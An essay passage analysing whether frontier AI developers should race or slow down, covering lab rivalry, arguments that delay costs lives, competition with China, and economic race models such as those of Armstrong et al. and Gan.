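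But the companies and governments that developers hope to influence can also influence them. The same commentary on Hassabis says he sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like Google's later deal with the Department of War would happen, and Google signed it anyway. A government that depends on a company's models may listen to its warnings, or it may just want more of the models. Governments listen to Geoffrey Hinton even though he doesn't run a laboratory. Perhaps only a few people have that kind of standing, but anyone who says they must build frontier AI to be heard should explain why they couldn't be heard without building it, as Hinton is.

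### Whether the new laboratories sped up the race

OpenAI's arrival immediately drove up pay for AI talent. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and proposed paying each member $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. When Brockman asked the following February how far to go for new recruits, Musk told him to go higher, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

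OpenAI published its research, which its rivals could use. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that releasing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever replied to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that a lab that kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete with Google might be "making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and apply it on a far larger scale.

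Karpathy was warning about a weak competitor, but OpenAI became a strong one, which sped up AI development in a different way. The writer Sebastian Mallaby says that Hassabis reacted to ChatGPT's success by declaring, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." This account is secondhand, from TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). But Google did merge its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind within five months of ChatGPT's release.

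Anthropic tried to avoid this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once it was no longer far ahead of what the public could use. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, so the delay is better evidence of its sincerity than any essay. The delay may have given the world a few extra months, but it didn't stop the race, and by 2026 Anthropic was one of the three leading companies.

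It is hard to say how much the newcomers mattered overall. Sutskever argued in 2017 that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had fast enough computers, and computers were getting faster with or without OpenAI. On that view, a new laboratory speeds up progress only slightly. But even a modest effect can cancel the benefit of careful leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer reaches superhuman AI first and 10% if a careful one does. Without a new laboratory, a careless developer is certain to get there first. A careful new laboratory with a 30% chance of getting there first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. If the extra competition makes all developers neglect safety enough to raise that risk by more than three percentage points, the founders have made the world more dangerous, even though they are as careful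 as they say.

### Whether the "race to the top" is working

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version of the argument a "race to the top". The computer scientist David Bau takes this to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious company sets the norms. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) admits that the reasoning had always sounded odd to him, "Convenient, even", although he believed in Anthropic and its people. When OpenAI held back an early model, GPT-2, in 2019, he thought the decision looked like theatre because OpenAI had nothing to lose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced.

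Bau changed his mind in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model and gave access first to defenders of important software. The danger had appeared in the laboratory, and Anthropic was giving up revenue during fierce competition. He concluded that the strategy was working, "at least so far".

His example shows that a leading company can restrain itself. But a race to the top also requires other companies to do the same, and five months later OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. OpenAI didn't ignore the danger, since Kahn reports that early signs of this cyber ability had led it to tighten its internal security. Defenders had also had months to prepare by the time of the release.

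Critics expect careful developers to give in eventually to the pressure to move faster. The researcher Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's founding case unpersuasive because it hardly mentioned anyone's incentives. The company's founders, funders and employees would all gain by going faster, and Matuschak's *Anthropic* argues that any company that says it will resist this pressure needs to explain how. One reader of the OpenAI emails was harsher, saying that clever and wealthy people had joined an arms race to steer it and had made things much worse than if they had refused to take part.

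OpenAI's history supports the critics. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. The principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the promise to stop competing and assist a more advanced project. He does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but that is a much looser commitment. While the promise stood, OpenAI never stopped competing to help another developer, though several former employees had built a rival whose main selling point was safety.

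A developer can also become less careful when its careful people leave. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that by August 2026 Hassabis was on his way out as head of Google DeepMind. Someone else may now have to act in his place at the decisive moment.

Bau and the critics agree that Anthropic faces pressure from Wall Street and the national security establishment. Bau wrote that the company would need sustained leadership and conviction to resist it. He and the critics disagree about whether Anthropic can resist it, and the Mythos decision doesn't settle that, because Anthropic made it while it was ahead and had less to lose by waiting. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic held back a model while a less careful rival was releasing a better one, and kept holding it back as customers left.

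Evidence about how rivals respond to Anthropic would help as much. If internal messages showed OpenAI or Google adopting an expensive precaution because Anthropic had done so, with no law requiring it, Bau would have evidence of the imitation his argument depends on. The critics would have a strong case if executives cited Anthropic's latest model as a reason to shorten their own testing. Both kinds of message may already exist, but nobody outside the companies has records of how they decided when to release their models in 2026.

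## The argument that delay costs lives and hands China the lead

Holding back a model can also do harm. If a model that would have found a cancer treatment is delayed by a year, patients may die waiting for it, and a hostile government may use that year to catch up. People who say that someone else will build AI anyway are only denying that their own work makes things worse. Those who point to the harm of delay are making a stronger claim, because if they are right, a company that could build powerful AI and refuses may be doing something wrong.

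### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes what people could gain from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks a few big discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology, and that a small number of people make them, often years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry the CRISPR system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit almost any gene.

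Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is open to even faster progress, but very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He expects the results to include the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He calls these guesses and expects to be wrong about the details.

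Even if Amodei is right about the pace of discovery, two things reduce the number of deaths that a delay would cause. Some people die of diseases that doctors can already treat, and he says that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends partly on poverty and inequality. Safer AI can also make some of the discoveries. One of his own examples is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do much else. A pause could cover only the training of the most capable general models and let developers keep building systems like AlphaFold. The deaths caused by a pause would therefore be those that dangerous models could prevent and safer ones couldn't.

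In that essay, Amodei doesn't use the benefits to argue for haste. He says he usually talks about risks because market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a lot to change the risks. If those benefits would arrive anyway, a single company can take credit only for bringing them sooner.

### The price of a year

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose AI would end all death on the day it arrived, unless it killed everyone instead. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone if developers launch it now, and *p′* the chance if they wait a year. Waiting costs 60 million lives, but it saves more people than it costs if

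*p* − *p′* > 0.0073 × (1 − *p′*).

When the risk is small, this means that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Evan Hubinger puts the risk at 10% or more. If a year of safety work removed a tenth of that, it would cut the risk by at least one percentage point, and the delay would be worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the same work would cut it by only half a point, and launching now would save more of the people alive today. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

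The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI ends all death, and only people now alive count | 0.73 |
| As above, but launching now carries a 50% risk | 0.37 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.37 |
| AI gives everyone ten more years of life and no more | 0.15 |
| Other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which AI would remove | 0.83 |
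| Ten future people count for every person now alive | 0.07 |

When the risk is high, fewer lives are lost by waiting, because many of the people an early launch would save from ordinary death would die in the launch instead. The fourth row counts years of life. A year's delay takes ten years from each of 60 million people, while extinction takes about 50 years from each of 8.2 billion people, the 40 they can expect now plus the ten that AI would add.

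A gap between the launch and the cures makes little difference to the number of lives lost to a delay. If the cures arrive ten years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year also delays the cures by a year, and the people they would have saved in that year die.

How people use the year matters far more. The calculations above assume that researchers spend it making AI safer. If companies instead spend it preparing a larger training run, the risk may not fall, and then the delay will have lost 60 million lives for no benefit.

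### Why the models recommend different speeds

Nick Bostrom has written papers that seem to give opposite advice. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a century's delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a point.

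In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for another paper. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. In that case, if the only choice were to launch now or never, launching now would give people longer lives on average as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

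In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers what happens if developers wait while safety research lowers the risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his tables put the best delay at zero for a starting risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and over nine years for 50%. The best delay is longer for someone who cares less about later years of life. Discounting those years by 3% a year raises the eight months to 2.6 years.

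Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

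His recommended waits depend heavily on one number. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, since a constant rate of 2.5% gives the average person 40 more years. The real figure is 0.73%, because most people alive today are still well short of old age. In the early years of a delay, his model therefore has more than three times too many people dying. His equations imply that developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

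(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his death rate gives a launch at a risk of about 19%. The real death rate gives about 6%. Developers who start from a 20% risk would then wait almost 12 years, not eight months. The true answer is a little shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even someone who cares only about people now alive may therefore have good reason to wait a long time.

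In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long people should keep using AI if it might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI makes people richer by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Waiting doesn't make it safer, so people only have to decide when to stop. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones starts with a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

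How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades as people get richer. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and humanity would have a one-in-three chance of dying out in that time. If the benefit fades faster, at a rate many economists find plausible, they should stop after four and a half years. Consumption would then grow by only 57%, but the total risk of extinction would be about 4%.

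Bostrom points out that far more risk is acceptable in Jones's model once AI can also make people live longer. This is because a second car does little for someone who already has one, while another decade of healthy life is worth nearly as much as the decade before.

Most of the disagreement about speed therefore comes from whom and what each author counts. If future generations count, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worthwhile. If only people alive today count, and assuming that AI could defeat ageing, a long delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. If AI mainly offers more wealth, even a small risk of extinction outweighs that benefit. More computing power or better forecasting won't settle whether people who don't yet exist should count.

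### Gambling for other people

Unlike Bostrom's patient, who decides for herself whether to have the operation, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, and some people have much more to gain from an early launch than others. By his figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year. If she cares only about her own survival, she should accept a year's delay that cuts the risk from AI by as little as 0.1 percentage points. An 85-year-old has nearly a 10% chance of dying within the year, so he would want the delay to cut the risk by almost 10 percentage points.

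The average of 0.73 points hides this difference because a minority of old and sick people pull it up. More than half of the world's population is under 35, so if people voted purely out of self-interest, most would choose to wait longer than the average implies. Bostrom replies that the old, the sick and the poor are already worse off, and that many of them can't wait for better odds. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favour an earlier launch. This is a serious reply, but it raises a question of fairness that a company has no special authority to settle for the world.

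Laboratory staff are mostly young, healthy and well paid, so by Bostrom's reasoning they have less to gain from haste than almost anyone, apart from the "profits and glory" that he says may go to people who take part in a successful launch. Binder's 2021 model, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, gives another reason to worry about who decides. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, because they don't count the loss of future generations.

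In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. At 58, he would gain more from a cure for ageing than most AI lab employees would, but he still doesn't want them to take that risk for him.

Bostrom says plainly that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but readers can easily miss that caveat. *Import AI 445* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, summarizes the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

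### Why China's lead might matter

On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke at an event run by the news site Breitbart. He said that if China pulled away from America on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that if Beijing won, there was "no day after tomorrow", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

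Amodei gives the reasoning for this kind of warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). A state with its own country of geniuses could outwit any state without one, a contest he compares to "a war between humans and mice". It could also control its own people without relying on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this kind of rule, because China is second only to America in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Once AI can build better AI, the leader may be impossible to catch. If companies in democracies agreed to slow down, he expects that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", since nobody could enforce a promise to stop.

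Bessent and Amodei draw different conclusions. Bessent wants America to win. Amodei wants democracies to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them, which would give democracies a few years' lead. He values a large lead partly because they could slow down and "spend" it on building AI more carefully. He still calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and sees room only for "a slight moderation".

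He also lists democracies, and AI companies such as his own, among the groups that might abuse this power.

American policy doesn't fit very well with Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A government that believed this would presumably start by refusing to sell China chips, but Amodei complained that policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls.

### How close China is

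In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

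Comparing one pair of buildings can't establish the balance between two countries. But if self-improving AI needs huge numbers of experiments, a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power will find it hard to get far ahead. Bessent himself described a much closer race, putting the American lead at three to six months, Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

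Copying helps explain how Chinese models can be so close to American ones with so much less hardware. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms do this with American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). On the day of his Breitbart appearance, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*).

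Nobody outside those companies knows how much the copying helps. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The official has a reason to understate what Chinese engineers can do by themselves, and people close to the developers have a reason to overstate it.

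If copying matters a lot, each stronger model that American companies release gives Chinese developers a better one to copy. A slower American frontier would then slow China too, though Amodei may still be right that China would keep going. Copying also weakens his plan to build up a lead and use it later, since a lead is hard to keep when rivals can copy it within months. An American company could protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then give up much of the revenue that pays for the next ones.

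### Whether Beijing sees the danger

Chinese officials have recently given some reasons to doubt Amodei's assumption that nobody could persuade China to stop. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

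Statements like these are easy to make. American laboratories have issued many similar warnings while training larger models, and Chinese leaders may be no more likely to act on theirs. But the Chinese Communist Party works hard to prevent anyone else from gaining power, so it has an obvious reason to fear a machine it can't control.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said Beijing was interested because America was ahead. If he is right, that is an argument for having a lead. Eight days after Bessent's Breitbart appearance, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that America was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. By October, Bessent was planning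 to propose a joint warning system for AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the United States and China would share their methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The talks show that both governments think some dangers are worth discussing with a rival, but they don't show that either government would slow its own AI development.

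### Whether racing would help

Even if slowing down would improve China's chances, it might still be worth doing, depending on how bad a Chinese lead would be. If a six-month delay cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but raised the chance that China takes the lead by 20 points, America should race only if a Chinese lead would be more than a tenth as bad as extinction. Amodei might well think it would be, because he fears a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to look more like today's balance of power with the roles reversed would choose to wait.

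In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People want to build it first because they think it would give its owner decisive power over everyone else. But if that is true, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. A hurried developer is also more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country wins. If the winner keeps control, a few people in its government or its companies would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

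They also think the contest may be more a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, in that each side would prefer to stop if it were confident that the other had stopped too. The problem would then be how to check what rivals do, which is hard but easier than changing what they want.

Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can reject much of this argument, because racing then carries little risk of losing control. Amodei is closer to that position than Katzke and Futerman, since he thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can also reject much of the argument, but then has less reason to fear a Chinese lead.

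In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and argued that American talk of a race could help to start one. His evidence is now more than a year old, and Chinese companies are competing hard. But his point about rhetoric still holds, because a Chinese official who hears that America sees "no day after tomorrow" unless it wins has a new reason to hurry. President Trump has given similar warnings. According to the report of Bessent's speech, these were aimed largely at people who want to slow AI or limit data centres, many of whom are Americans.

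The fear of China also weakens the argument about lost cures. If Chinese developers are three to six months behind and would carry on alone, an American halt would delay the cures by about that long, and 15 to 30 million people would die as a result. That toll is terrible, but far smaller than the toll of a delay lasting many years. If an American halt would hold back medicine for decades, then China can't be close behind, so people who use both arguments should say how far behind they think China is.

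### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the Second World War began. He feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he decided he no longer had a reason to be there, and left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

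Rotblat gave his account in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat faded, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral worries and were happy to let others decide.

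His colleagues had joined a race against Germany and kept working after Germany dropped out. For those who stayed out of curiosity, fear of Germany can't have been the only motive, and it may never have been the main one. AI researchers who cite China may also have other motives that would keep them working if China stopped.

But the original fear may still have been sincere. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and in 1942 nobody in America could be sure how far they had got. Some of those who stayed may also have been right to, since Japan was still fighting. Rotblat was writing 40 years later, after a long career campaigning against nuclear weapons, and may have remembered his colleagues' reasons as simpler than they were. His departure didn't stop the project, which tested the bomb less than seven months later.

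China hasn't dropped out of AI, so nobody at a laboratory today has received the news that Rotblat did. The threat from China might instead fade gradually, as the gap in computing power widens or inspectors gain access to Chinese data centres, and a researcher could easily keep finding reasons to wait for one more sign. She can guard against this by writing down now what she would have to learn about China to stop using it as a reason to build.

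## How rivalry and investors narrow a company's choices

An American laboratory's closest rivals are other American laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and their leaders often say that competition leaves them little room to slow down. They could mean that a rival would overtake the company, that it has bills to pay, or that shareholders would object. Companies have much more control over some of these pressures than over others.

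### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest account of the first pressure, rivalry. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of building a working AI rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

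Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Elon Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest an *e* close to 1.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win and also more dangerous if it does. It keeps cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they balance at a safety level of

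*µ* / (*e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of teams and *µ* measures how much capability varies between them. If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. A large *µ* means that skill usually decides the race, so cutting corners gains little.

With *µ* set at 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
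|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, as one would expect. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge about capability. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close second, because the leader has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity (*e*) is 1, it cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

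Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can test each other's released models within hours. But in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, each team makes one decision and only one team wins. Unlike the teams in that race, real AI companies can respond to a rival's move, make agreements and earn good money in second place.

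### What Gan's model adds

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the AI race over time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model follows three companies through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and its computing power doubles every six months.

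Using a powerful model adds some risk every month, and so does training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Going slowly gives researchers more time to learn but also prolongs exposure to these risks, and in the baseline the extra learning reduces danger by more than the extra exposure adds.

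A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

Suppose one company considers slowing down by a month. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance. If all three companies slowed together, none would lose ground, and the slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut *H* by 0.0025, enough to offset the month's delay in getting the money. A company that slows alone needs a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 again offsets the delay, and another 0.005 is needed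 because the company ignores the benefit to the other two. The remaining 0.075 makes up for its worse odds of winning the prize.

The gap between those two thresholds is the gap between what is good for one company and what is good for all three. It produces very different speeds:

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
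| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the best one for the companies themselves. Gan does not count anything that customers and the rest of humanity stand to lose. So even three purely selfish companies would choose to take almost six years if they could all commit to the rule.

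Making companies put more computing power into safety reduces the risk less than one might hope. If all three had to devote 25% to it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4% under the common rule but would still be 54% without it, because being safer lets companies race harder, and they raise their research share to 75%.

### Where the model fails

Gan assumes both the 75% and the racing speed. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a plausible range. Gan set the racing speed at 50% and then calculated how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for companies to choose that pace at that level of danger. The model therefore can't show that AI is this dangerous or that companies race this hard.

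Gan also tries 25%, which happens to be the top of the range that Dario Amodei has given for the chance of AI destroying humanity. The common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%. The prize also matters less in this milder case, where it explains 44% of the gap between racing and the rule, compared with 65% in the baseline. The prize's share depends on whether Gan removes the prize from the model before or after making each company count the full danger of its own research, so both figures are averages over the two possible orders.

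If the risk is below about 12%, no reward for speed, large or small, makes all three companies settle on a 50% research share. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, although the survey question was broader. The model also breaks down if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month at a dangerous level is then riskier, so hurrying through that level avoids more danger. With a nine-month takeoff and a 50% research share, the danger avoided by hurrying cancels more than half of the benefit of extra learning, compared with about a quarter in the baseline. A company whose rivals devote 50% to research then does better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as it can. However, the companies race faster when Gan shortens the takeoff but keeps the original reward for speed.

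Other simplifications may matter as much. Each company picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't speed up when a rival gets close. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, and that customers bring in no money, which is strange because the companies it represents depend on revenue.

### What one company's restraint would achieve

Suppose one of the three companies alone cuts its research share to 0.06%. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve. But 18 percentage points is a large effect for one company to have, and it counts against the argument that the race makes stopping alone useless.

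Gan's formulas imply that a company that slowed down alone would arrive about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value would fall by about a fifth, even though it would be much more likely to survive. A company that cares only about its own value therefore keeps racing. But if it also valued humanity's survival for its own sake, at even a third of what the company expects to be worth if all goes well, slowing down alone would be the better choice by its own standards.

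I wouldn't put much weight on the exact fraction. A more serious problem is that Gan treats all three companies as equally dangerous, which leaves out Anthropic's main reason for staying in front. If the careful company drops out, the remaining race may be worse than the model suggests. So when a company says it values safety but can't slow down alone, it is relying on the claim that it is more careful than its rivals, because rivalry by itself doesn't support that conclusion.

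The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also studied firms that share the risk of a disaster. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The companies in Gan's model race at a 75% risk, but only because Gan made the prize tempting enough. If Fudenberg and Koh are closer to the truth, companies that came to believe the danger was very high would have a reason of their own to stop racing, so persuading them of the danger would be very useful.

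Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they know less. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. They have no agreement to protect, so knowing about a rival can only frighten or tempt them. Firms trying to keep to a slow pace need to know whether a rival is cheating.

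Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But they would have to publish everything, and foreign rivals would get the findings too.

Competition law may also narrow a company's choices. Companies could try to end a race that none of them wants by talking to each other, but rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case could deter them, even if they would win it.

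### What a leading model pays for

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He added that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year, and that its safety work made this harder. A few days earlier the company had raised $30 billion from investors who valued it at $380 billion.

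Survival and tenfold growth are very different goals. To grow tenfold in a year, a company has to grow 78% every quarter. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called this disappointing and blamed it largely on a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

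Revenue depends on having a leading model, but Anthropic's sales still grew by almost half in the quarter when it fell behind. Amodei has said that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company." That may well be true of leaving the race altogether, but Anthropic evidently survived a few months with weaker models.

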